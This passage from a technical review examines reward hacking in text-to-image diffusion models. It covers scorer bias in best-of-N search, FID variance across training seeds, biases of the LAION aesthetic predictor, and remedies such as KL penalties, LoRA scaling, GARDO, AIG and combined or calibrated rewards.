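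Choosing the highest-scoring image from only four can change what the pictures show. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* compares the skin tone of best-of-four winners with that of random picks. On synthetic faces, the LAION aesthetic predictor's winners were darker by 26 degrees on a standard skin-tone scale, or about one of the six steps dermatologists use. On real faces that shift disappeared, but PickScore's winners were 3.2 degrees darker than random picks and HPSv2's were 4.3 degrees lighter. Both of these real-face shifts were small but statistically significant.

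### Searching with one scorer

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tried best-of-N on the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev. They allowed 2,880 passes through the network for each of 200 prompts, enough for 96 candidates at 30 passes each. They picked winners by aesthetic score, CLIP similarity, ImageReward or the average of a candidate's ranks on all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, then graded the winners from 0 to 100.

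| Winner picked by | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity (rescaled) | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP similarity | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Searching by either aesthetic score or CLIP similarity lowered the other. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, where "verifier" means the scorer. The losses are only 2% to 3%, much milder than the collapse that training on such scores can cause. They note that search doesn't change the generator, so every image selected is one it could already have made.

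Gemini's grade, an average of five ratings, rose in every search, but the ratings didn't rise equally. In a similar run with the average rank and 64 rounds of search, originality went from 67.6 to 75.4, emotional resonance from 74.0 to 79.3 and accuracy to the prompt from 89.4 to 93.8. Visual quality only went from 93.0 to 93.6, and internal consistency stayed at 97.0. No human raters took part, so we don't know whether people would also find the pictures more original, more moving and closer to the prompt.

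The damage from a badly matched scorer is clearer on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures show the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. With a search budget equivalent to 64 candidates, picking by aesthetic score lowered five of the six results; texture, for example, fell from 0.629 to 0.583. Picking by ImageReward raised all six. Some of that gain may come from shared bias, because ImageReward is built on BLIP and the test uses a version of BLIP to check colour, shape and texture. But ImageReward also gave the best results on position and number, which the test checks with an object detector.

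*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion when selecting the best of 195 images. ImageReward and LLaVA-OneVision, a much slower vision-language model, gave the best results on such prompts and the least hacking.

Ma and colleagues also searched with ImageNet classifiers, choosing the starting noise whose image scored highest for the requested category. As the search grew, the Inception Score and precision kept rising, but recall fell and FID eventually got worse. The chosen images looked more like typical members of their categories, and the set lost variety. When they instead added whichever batch of images lowered FID the most, FID improved steadily, much as it did with weighted resampling. They present that run only as a proof of concept, since developers usually can't search with the final metric.

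Two less aggressive algorithms, which search for better noise only near a promising candidate or partway through denoising, preserved more variety on ImageNet. On the 200 text prompts, they raised the target score less than plain best-of-N did, and Gemini graded their images lower.

Faster scorers let a search cover more candidates in the same time. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, score the generator's internal features directly, without first turning every candidate into pixels. This cut the time for generating and scoring by 63.3% compared with using a vision-language model, and GenEval rose by 2.7% for the same total time. The extra candidates help only if the scorer's rare large errors stay rare among the images it selects. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that images found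 by search could serve as adversarial examples against the scorer, and suggests training a more robust scorer on them.

### Lucky training runs

Choosing among trained models works the same way, with FID as the score. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured how much chance variation in FID there is that selection can exploit. They trained 25 copies of SiT-B/2, a diffusion-type ImageNet generator, with the same recipe and different random seeds. The seed determines the network's initial parameters, the order of the training images and the noise added to them. They then generated ten sets of images from each copy.

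The 250 FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.14 when new images were drawn from the same network, and about three times as large, 0.44, for the average FID when the network was retrained. Researchers who report error bars usually redraw the images and keep the network, so they miss the larger variation from retraining.

The best of the 25 networks had an average FID of 33.75, compared with 34.74 across all 25. A team that trained 25 copies and published the best could report a 2.8% lower FID without improving its method. The best network is probably slightly better than the others, because distances in DINOv2 features ranked the 25 in almost the same order as FID did. But another team using the same method will most likely get an average network.

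The standard deviation between runs stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of FID, with a median of 1.3%, across four model sizes and up to 2 million training steps. For the largest model, the luckiest run reached the same FID as the unluckiest in half as many steps. A comparison of single runs could therefore make a lucky seed look like a faster training method.

Dufour and colleagues turn the median into an error bar. If F is the average FID of N separately trained networks, the 95% interval is about

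F ± 0.0254 F / √N

A claimed improvement compares two uncertain numbers, so the margin it has to clear is √2 times as wide:

| Training runs per method | Margin as a share of FID | Margin at an FID of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.7% | 0.11 |

This agrees with the paper's statement that a gain below about 3% to 4% needs several runs to confirm it, though its closing advice puts the threshold at 2%. According to the researchers, published methods routinely differ by 0.1. Their figures come from one family of models on one dataset, and the spread may differ for text-to-image systems or for models with an FID near 2. The figures also describe the spread between honest runs of one recipe, so the margin has to be larger still if one team publishes the best of many runs and the other publishes its only run.

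### Settings chosen by FID

The network with the best FID can also change with the settings used to measure it. Dufour and colleagues tuned classifier-free guidance separately for each network and set of starting noise, which took about 14 FID measurements per tuning. The average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the relative spread between networks halved. But 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking, so the best network without guidance wasn't reliably the best with it.

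The problem was worse for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Without guidance, FID was best at the highest rate tested, at which 3 of 10 runs of the smallest model failed completely. With tuned guidance, it was best at about half that rate. For the two middle model sizes, choosing the rate by unguided FID made the guided FID 8% to 12% worse.

The setting with the lowest FID may not produce the images people like best. The clearest measured evidence comes from comparing whole models. A developer choosing a face generator by FID would have kept Projected GAN, although people chose StyleGAN2-ADA's faces far more often. The evidence for sampler settings is less direct because Lee and Pak's test of denoising steps compared FID with ImageReward, not with human votes.

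Stronger guidance makes individual pictures more typical and the set less varied. FID reflects both changes, but someone looking at one picture notices only the first. Choosing the guidance scale by FID can therefore give a lower value than a user who wants a single convincing picture would choose. Nichol and colleagues avoided this problem in GLIDE by choosing the scales with human votes.

### What the LAION predictor selects

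Developers also select training data by score. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, used its aesthetic predictor to sort billions of web images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of those (one in 1,900) scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on the larger collection, and researchers often use the smaller one for further training.

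In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) counted words in image captions and found that images whose captions mention women passed the predictor's 6.5 threshold more often than chance would predict, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. The selected set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" and none with "non-binary". This doesn't prove that the predictor responds to gender itself, because images captioned "woman" may also differ in lighting, pose or setting.

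They also scored two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no works from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Many works in those collections are three-dimensional objects, which the predictor tends to score lower, so the museum results don't separate the effect of culture from that of medium.

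The effect of style on scores is clearer in WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western art. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of its images but 73% of those scoring at least 6.5. The predictor scored 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, at that threshold or higher, but only 1 of 762 by Picasso and none of 4,968 abstract paintings.

The ratings used to train the predictor are a likely explanation. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site and dated from 2002 to 2012. Voters there also judged how well a photograph fitted the contest's theme, but the predictor learned from their average scores without information about the theme. Another 34% of the training images were AI-generated, and 50 enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of the ratings for those. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining training images. LAION's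 founder, who built the predictor alone, said he chose the mix of datasets by his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor on other ratings, so they can't say how much each of these choices contributed.

### The "AI look"

Krea, a company that makes image generators, argued in 2025 that filters like this help give AI pictures a recognizable look. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), which quotes Krea's account, describes that look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. Krea found the LAION predictor strongly biased towards women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. A generator trained on images that pass such a filter would learn those traits even if nobody later trained it on an aesthetic score.

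Krea develops image models and published this view while launching one designed to avoid the look. Taylor and colleagues' results support the part about women, but the researchers didn't measure blur or softness. Krea also blamed other causes, including developers' focus on technical benchmarks and their training of models on the pooled preferences of people with different tastes. The FLUX experiments showed that training on preference scores can also produce glossy surfaces. Measuring how much filtering contributes would require training two generators on the same collection, one with the filter and one without.

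Krea later followed its own argument. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues point out that a quality filter may reject a photograph that was blurred on purpose for artistic effect. They use aesthetic and quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, never to show high-scoring ones more often during training.

That is safer, probably because a mild filter adds very little of the scorer's error to the selected images. In the best-of-N model, with quality and error equally variable, discarding the lowest-scoring 5% of images raises the average error of the rest by only 0.08, while keeping the top one in 1,900 raises it by about 2.5. Lee and colleagues also remove AI-generated pictures from the initial training data, because they found that even a small share biased the model's output.

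## Limiting how far training moves the generator

Developers who keep using a flawed score can still reduce the damage by limiting how far training moves the generator from the base model. They can stop training early, penalize changes during training, or undo part of the change afterwards. All three methods assume that the base model's pictures are acceptable and that the worst failures are very different from them.

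### The best generator under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

J(p) = average reward − β · KL( p ‖ base )

Here p is the generator's distribution of pictures for a prompt, "base" is the base model's distribution, and β sets the price of drifting away from it. Without the penalty, the best generator draws only the top-scoring picture. To find the best one with the penalty, define

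p*(x) = base(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting the result into J gives

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best generator is p*. This is the base model's distribution with each picture's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

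Suppose a base model draws three kinds of picture, which the scorer gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Kind of picture | Reward | Base share | Best share at β = 1 | Best share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Attractive | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Garish | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

If people like only the attractive pictures, the scorer is wrong about the garish ones. As the penalty weakens, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 and then 1.94, while the share of pictures that people like rises from 30% to 38% and then falls to 5%. With a strong enough penalty, training on a flawed score can therefore still improve the pictures modestly. But the right β depends on how wrong the score is, which the developer doesn't know.

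He and colleagues compare two pictures under this optimum:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [ base(x₁) / base(x₂) ] · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

The penalty preserves variety among pictures with equal rewards, because they keep their original proportions relative to each other. It also makes the base model's weaknesses harder to correct. If the base model almost never draws eleven apples, a generator that draws them reliably incurs a large penalty.

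Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models' finished pictures exactly. Developers instead add up the divergences at the individual denoising steps, a sum which, as Jena and colleagues note, is an upper bound on the true value. In Flow-GRPO each step contributes

‖ x̄ − x̄_base ‖² / ( 2σ²Δt )

where x̄ and x̄_base are the means that the two models predict for the next picture, and σ²Δt is the variance of the noise added at that step. Because the sum is only an upper bound, it can charge a generator for taking a different route to the same pictures.

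### Stopping early and scaling back

Clark and colleagues compared three restraints on generators trained with DRaFT. They stopped training early, added a KL penalty at the last denoising step, or finished training and then shrank the LoRA add-on. The last method replaces each weight matrix with

W = W_base + α · (LoRA change)

where α = 1 keeps the whole change and α = 0 restores the base model. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check the results, and LoRA scaling worked best. They also used it on their large model trained on three scores, with α = 0.75.

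A developer can try many values of α, or many stopping points, after a single training run, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own run. The evidence that scaling gives better pictures is weaker, because HPSv2 and PickScore are further-trained copies of the same version of CLIP. Even so, gains on one carried over only partly to the other. Training directly on HPSv2 raised that score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain.

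Jena and colleagues offer an explanation of what scaling does. Near the trained parameters θ*, they approximate the training loss as a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H, and add a penalty for distance from the base parameters:

(θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + a (θ − θ_base)ᵀ H (θ − θ_base)

The minimum is at

θ = θ_base + (θ* − θ_base) / (1 + a)

which is LoRA scaling with α = 1/(1 + a). An α of 0.75 corresponds to a = 1/3. Scaling therefore acts like a penalty on changes to the parameters, where a KL penalty charges for changes to the output. The argument needs the bowl shape to hold all the way back to the base model, which is doubtful after long training.

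Their experiments don't show that LoRA scaling is better in general. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on each preference score and plotted reward against diversity. Scaling tended to beat the KL penalty after training on PickScore, but the order reversed after training on HPSv2, the score that Clark and colleagues had used. The two studies measured success differently, one by a second preference score and the other by diversity, so both results can be correct.

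The same study shows that a KL penalty can be awkward to tune. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours. Stable Diffusion XL produced good pictures at a strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

Clark and colleagues had less success with dropout in the scorer and a bonus for diversity, perhaps partly because of how they calculated the bonus. To save computation, they paired the pictures in each training batch by reversing its order, then measured the difference within each pair by Euclidean distance or by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The small runs used batches of four, which gave only two comparisons. The paired pictures could also come from different prompts, so a generator could earn the bonus by drawing cats that differed from dogs, even if every cat looked the same.

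### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

Flow-GRPO provides the strongest case for the penalty. Liu and colleagues used the penalty to keep image quality almost intact on GenEval without giving up accuracy. They tuned its strength so that the divergence stayed small and almost constant throughout training. They conclude that the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, because a generator trained with it can match the reward of one trained without it and keep its image quality, although it needs more training.

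*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the penalty mainly slowed training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images looked similarly hacked. Images from runs trained on preference scores had recurring styles and colours, while those from runs trained on rule-based scores such as GenEval had missing backgrounds and repeated structures. The paper gives no measurements for this observation and does not state the strength of the penalty, so it is weaker evidence than the Flow-GRPO results.

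He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that doesn't need the probability of each denoising step.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
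| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the restrained generator's GenEval score rose while its PickScore and HPSv3 both fell, as Liang and colleagues would expect. By the end, its PickScore was almost as low as the unrestrained generator's, and it had lost most of the same variety. But its HPSv3 was still above the base model's and far above the unrestrained generator's 5.66. The 0.04 gap between the two generators' GenEval scores is unlikely to explain such a large difference in HPSv3. The penalty therefore prevented some of the damage in this case, rather than only delaying it.

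The formula for p* suggests when to expect each outcome. Of all the generators with a given average reward, p* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Staying close to the base model helps only if good pictures can earn that reward. In the example with three kinds of picture, any generator with an average reward of 1.94 must draw garish pictures at least 94% of the time, however it was trained and whatever the penalty.

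GenEval leaves more room for good images, since a beautiful picture with the right number of objects gets full marks. But the penalty still favours whichever solution is closest to the base model. If leaving out the background changes the generator less than learning to count objects in a busy scene, the penalty may steer it towards that shortcut.

### A second reward as a restraint

Liang and colleagues had more success adding a second reward. Training on GenEval alone often produced the requested objects in bare scenes. When they added HPS, the objects remained and the scenes became richer and more natural. The second reward delayed the hacking and made it milder. The shortcuts could still become dominant if training ran long enough, so they still recommend early stopping.

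They also trained on CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together, with equal weights. The table shows their method's results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance.

| Score | Base model | Trained on that score alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.228 | 0.303 | 0.277 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.175 | 0.364 | 0.313 |
| GenEval | 0.201 | 0.976 | 0.924 |

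Each score rose less in the joint run. Because training used all three scores, these figures measure how much combining the rewards reduced the gains, not how much hacking it prevented. The paper relies on sample images to assess the effect on hacking.

### Penalizing only the doubtful pictures

A KL penalty discourages every change to the generator, including the ones a developer wants. A counting test by He and colleagues measured this effect. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the base model got right 1% of the time. A generator trained without the penalty reached 28%, but one trained with a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.04) reached only 9%.

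*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a strong penalty for moving away from the base model can pull the generator towards the low-quality pictures that the base model makes without classifier-free guidance. Its method instead bases the penalty on the guided model and adjusts the penalty's strength according to the reward.

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, applies the penalty only to pictures whose reward looks suspicious. For each picture it computes

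U = w(trained score) − average of w(other scores)

where w is the share of the batch that the picture beats on a given score. The other scores are the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose a picture beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 20% on looks and 30% on ImageReward. Then U = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, a sign that the text recogniser may be rewarding a bad picture. At the start of training, the penalty covers the 10% of pictures with the highest U. This share grows when the average U exceeds its recent range and shrinks when it falls below it.

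GARDO also replaces the reference model. Whenever the divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest, the current generator becomes the new reference. This stops the penalty from dominating late in training, but it also removes the fixed anchor. If training reached the optimum before each reset, every round would multiply the distribution by exp(r/β) again. Four rounds at β = 1 would give

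base(x) · exp( 4r(x) )

which is the optimum for β = 0.25, with 95% garish pictures. In practice, resets come long before the optimum, but the principle holds: a moving reference limits the speed of the drift, not its total. GARDO's protection against hacking therefore depends mostly on picking out the right pictures to penalize.

To preserve variety, GARDO multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in its group, measured in the features of the encoder DINOv3. This distance is usually below 1, so the multiplication mainly gives near-copies less credit.

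### GARDO on legible text

He and colleagues' main illustration uses the prompt "A storefront with 'GARDO' written on it". A text recogniser reads the sign, and the reward is

r = max( 1 − edits / letters, 0 )

where "edits" is the number of single-letter changes needed to correct the text. A sign that reads "GARDA" needs one change in five letters and earns 0.8. Nothing in the formula concerns the rest of the picture. Ordinary Flow-GRPO training produced noisy storefronts with blurry backgrounds and artifacts, while GARDO's were cleaner and more varied.

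The next table compares several versions of training on this reward. Some runs don't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. As an earlier example showed, that division turns a near tie into a strong training signal.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
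| No penalty, no division | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| KL penalty, no division | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

Dropping the division barely reduced text accuracy and restored a little quality. GARDO learned nearly as fast as training without a penalty and kept PickScore and HPSv3 at about the base model's level. With more training, text accuracy rose further and both scores fell slightly, as one might expect when the reference moves.

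The ordinary KL penalty matched GARDO on PickScore and did slightly better on HPSv3, but its text accuracy was lower after the same number of steps. Liu and colleagues found that restrained training eventually catches up, so this comparison mostly shows that GARDO is faster.

GARDO did less well in the GenEval runs. Its GenEval score reached 0.95, the same as training without a penalty, but its HPSv3 score was 9.27, below the base model's 9.70. Without a penalty, HPSv3 fell to 6.73, so GARDO avoided most of the loss. The ordinary penalty gave an HPSv3 score of 10.17, but a GenEval score of only 0.81.

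The best evidence for GARDO comes from DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the GARDO run scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, both higher than the KL-penalized run's scores after 1,200 steps. In the counting test, the model trained with GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the model trained without a penalty.

GARDO can't flag a fault that the other two scorers also miss. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that the aesthetic predictor is poor at detecting malformed objects. The diversity results also warrant caution, because the diversity measure and the training term both use DINOv3.

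### Letting the base model start the picture

Jena and colleagues restrain the generator only when it generates an image. They argue that KL penalties and LoRA scaling restrain every denoising step equally, although early steps settle the composition and late steps fill in detail. In a toy example with two clusters of data, sampling from a very noisy point could still end in either cluster, while sampling from a lightly noised point stayed in one.

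Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), blends the predictions of the base model and the trained model:

prediction = γ(t) · base + (1 − γ(t)) · trained

γ(t) = 1 − ( (T − t)/T )^p

The step number t counts down from T, where the image is pure noise, to 0. With p = 2, the base model has all the weight at the start, 75% halfway through and 44% with a quarter of the steps left. Users can change p without retraining, but every step needs a prediction from both models.

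For generators trained on PickScore, AIG gave more variety at a given reward than either KL penalties or LoRA scaling. Its lead was smaller after training on HPSv2. In a user study, 36 people cast over 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine pictures. They found AIG's pictures more varied and better looking than those of the unrestrained DRaFT model, and no worse at matching the prompt. The study didn't include LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether people would notice AIG's advantage over those methods, which take less compute.

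AIG works only if a high-scoring picture lies close to each of the base model's compositions. Jena and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for changes of style, but not for corrections to the number or position of objects, which the early steps largely determine. AIG also uses the trained model for the last steps, where Shen, Li and colleagues found that training caused the most oversaturation and smoothing. It can therefore restore varied poses and backgrounds but still give every image the finish that the scorer rewards.

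## Correcting, combining and updating the score

Keeping a generator close to its base model limits the damage from a flawed score but does not fix the score. Developers can also change the score itself by averaging several scorers, adding one that detects a known defect, canceling a known bias, or retraining the scorer while the generator learns. The new score is still a proxy for image quality, so each of these changes needs an independent check.

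### Averaging several scores

Suppose scorer i gives a picture

score_i = Q + S + E_i

where Q is the picture's quality, S is an error that all the scorers share, and E_i is an error of scorer i alone. If the errors are independent and S and E_i each have a variance of 0.5, a single scorer's total error has a variance of 1. Averaging four scorers lowers this to 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, but no number of scorers can bring it below 0.5.

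PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all use CLIP features, so a weakness in those features probably belongs to S. A generator that exploits the weakness raises all three scores, and their average rises just as much.

Combining scorers with opposite biases looks more promising. Shen, Li and colleagues give the example of adding CLIP similarity, which tends to favour dark pictures, to offset the strong colours that HPSv2.1 rewards. They argue that this changes only how much each bias counts, so the result is a compromise between two faults. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP similarity to DanceGRPO's HPS reward, GenEval rose from 0.522 to 0.581, but ImageReward fell from 1.664 to 1.520, further below the base model's 1.670.

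Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, combined PickScore with ImageReward, which builds on BLIP instead of CLIP. For some prompts they also charged for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ · variance

With λ = 1, a picture that gets 0.9 from both scorers has a final score of 0.9. One that gets 0.9 and 0.3 has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, so its final score is 0.51. The penalty is zero when both scorers make the same mistake.

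To test the scores, they had three people judge whether each of 27,500 pictures matched its prompt. Given a matching and a non-matching picture for the same prompt, PickScore with the calibration described below ranked the matching one higher 78.0% of the time. Using both scorers raised this to 82.2%.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame reward hacking on two causes. One is that training uses the same target for every prompt, although the best score a good picture can get varies from prompt to prompt. The usual loss is

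loss = C − Σ w_k R_k

where R_k is the k-th score, w_k its weight and C a constant meant as an upper limit. If acceptable pictures of a prompt reach at most 0.7, training towards 0.9 can succeed only with unacceptable ones.

The argument needs a correction. C has no effect on this loss's gradient, so training would be identical with C = 0.7. The problem is instead that the loss keeps falling however high the scores go, so training keeps raising them even after the pictures are as good as they can be.

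The other cause is weak scorers. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred picture 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, compared with 87.6% for ICT and 88.5% for HP. Ba and five of the other researchers had helped develop ICT, HP and one of the two test sets, so the gap may be smaller on other data.

Their method, PG-OT, gives each prompt its own target:

1. Generate 50 pictures per prompt with the base model and score each with all four scorers.
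2. Keep the Pareto front, meaning the pictures that no other picture equals or beats on every score while beating them on at least one.
3. During training, find new pictures that the front dominates, and move their scores towards the front at the lowest total cost. The cost of a move is the squared distance between the two sets of scores.
4. Every 100 steps, ask GPT-4o to look for early signs of damage. If it finds any, drop the scorer responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator.
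5. Once only stable scorers remain, replace the fixed front with the best pictures from the current batch.

Suppose two scorers give four of the base model's pictures scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.8). The third picture scores lower than the second on both, so the other three form the Pareto front. The method measures a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.6) by squared distance, which is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. This stage stops raising a picture's scores once they match the front, whereas the ordinary loss has no such stopping point.

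In the main run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o detected oversaturation and vertical stripes at step 200, and the program dropped HPS. The program dropped CLIP at step 600 because of pixelated textures, leaving only ICT and HP for the final stage.

The table shows how often each trained model's picture beat the base model's on several scores at once. The last column gives PG-OT's win rate against each model, as judged by ten annotators.

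| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | PG-OT's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 76.3% |
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The middle columns aren't independent evidence, because training used all four scores. Three scores that training didn't use (ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor) rose slightly, with ImageReward going from 1.150 to 1.181. The human votes are better evidence, though the published win rates are all multiples of 1/93, so each may be based on as few as 93 judgements.

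It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the Pareto front. No weighted sum in the comparison used only ICT and HP, so dropping the two weak scorers could explain part of PG-OT's lead. People preferred PG-OT to training on HP alone by a much smaller margin than they preferred it to the sum of all four scorers.

### Adding a detector for defects

Combining scores can't correct a fault that none of them detects. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for the malformed rackets and limbs that appeared under all their other rewards. It uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining it. The model answers whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is

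ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

The researchers optimized the question instead of the network, using about 200 labelled examples. A program tested a question on the examples, collected the wrong answers, had a language model suggest what had gone wrong, and used the suggestions to rewrite the question. It kept the versions that made the correct answers most probable and repeated the process. An optimized question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate surrealism.

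ArtifactReward scored the intact picture higher in 161 of the 202 test pairs (80%), compared with 133 for ImageReward, the best existing score. The tuning and test sets are similar in size, which suggests that the researchers may have tuned the question on some of the test pairs. If they did, the 80% is probably too high.

They then added ArtifactReward to the HPS reward and trained both sizes of Janus-Pro again. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE.

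| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.3000 | 0.5760 | 0.5470 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 |

With ArtifactReward, the larger model's realism rose well above the base model's 0.5470. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic ratings to less exaggerated colours.

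GPT-4o didn't supply the reward, so its ratings are more independent than ArtifactReward's own score, but no people judged the results. The ratings also don't show how much of the gain comes from better-formed objects, since calmer colours alone could make a picture look more realistic.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses similar detectors for several known forms of reward hacking. A detector can catch unrequested garbled text by checking a single picture. Gradual style drift may not be visible in one picture, so the detector compares the picture with one that the frozen base model makes from the same prompt.

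### Cancelling a bias by changing the prompt

Some biases raise a picture's score whatever the prompt says. Scoring the same picture against two or more prompts can cancel them. Kim and colleagues do this to measure how confident a scorer is that a picture matches its prompt. For "two dogs", they also score the picture against similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" and "three cats". The calibrated score is

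exp( r₀/τ ) / ( exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ) )

where r₀ is the score for the real prompt, r₁ to r_m are the scores for the wrong ones, and τ controls how much small differences count. With τ = 0.2, scores of 0.8 for "two dogs", 0.4 for "three dogs" and 0.2 for "three cats" give 0.84. If "three dogs" also scores 0.8, the result drops to 0.49.

Suppose strong colours add 0.1 to all these scores. Each exponential grows by the same factor, so the calibrated score doesn't change and the generator gains nothing from the colours.

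The effect of calibration depends on the choice of wrong prompts. With wrong prompts written by a language model, calibration raised PickScore's accuracy on pairs of matching and non-matching pictures from 76.4% to 78.0%, but with random ones it lowered accuracy to 64.1%. Using the second scorer improved accuracy more than calibration did.

Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the calibrated combination of scorers, and three annotators compared its pictures with those from ordinary PickScore and ImageReward training. With supervised training on high-scoring pictures, annotators preferred the combination's pictures about twice as often as the others for matching the prompt, and image quality was similar. With reinforcement learning, the combination's lead on matching the prompt was larger, but its image quality was worse.

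They suspect this happened because the people who labelled their benchmark mainly judged how well the images matched the prompt. Another possible reason is that the formula cancels anything that raises all the scores equally, including real beauty and sharpness as well as garish colours.

### SRPO and D2-Align

SRPO, the method that Shen, Li and colleagues propose, uses the same kind of cancellation to change a picture's style. It adds a phrase for a wanted quality, such as realism, to the prompt, and a phrase for an unwanted one to a second copy. If the scorer's text encoder turns these into the vectors C₁ and C₂, the reward is

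f(x) · C₁ − f(x) · C₂ = f(x) · ( C₁ − C₂ )

where f(x) is the image vector. Whatever the two text vectors have in common drops out, including a general taste for reddish or glossy pictures.

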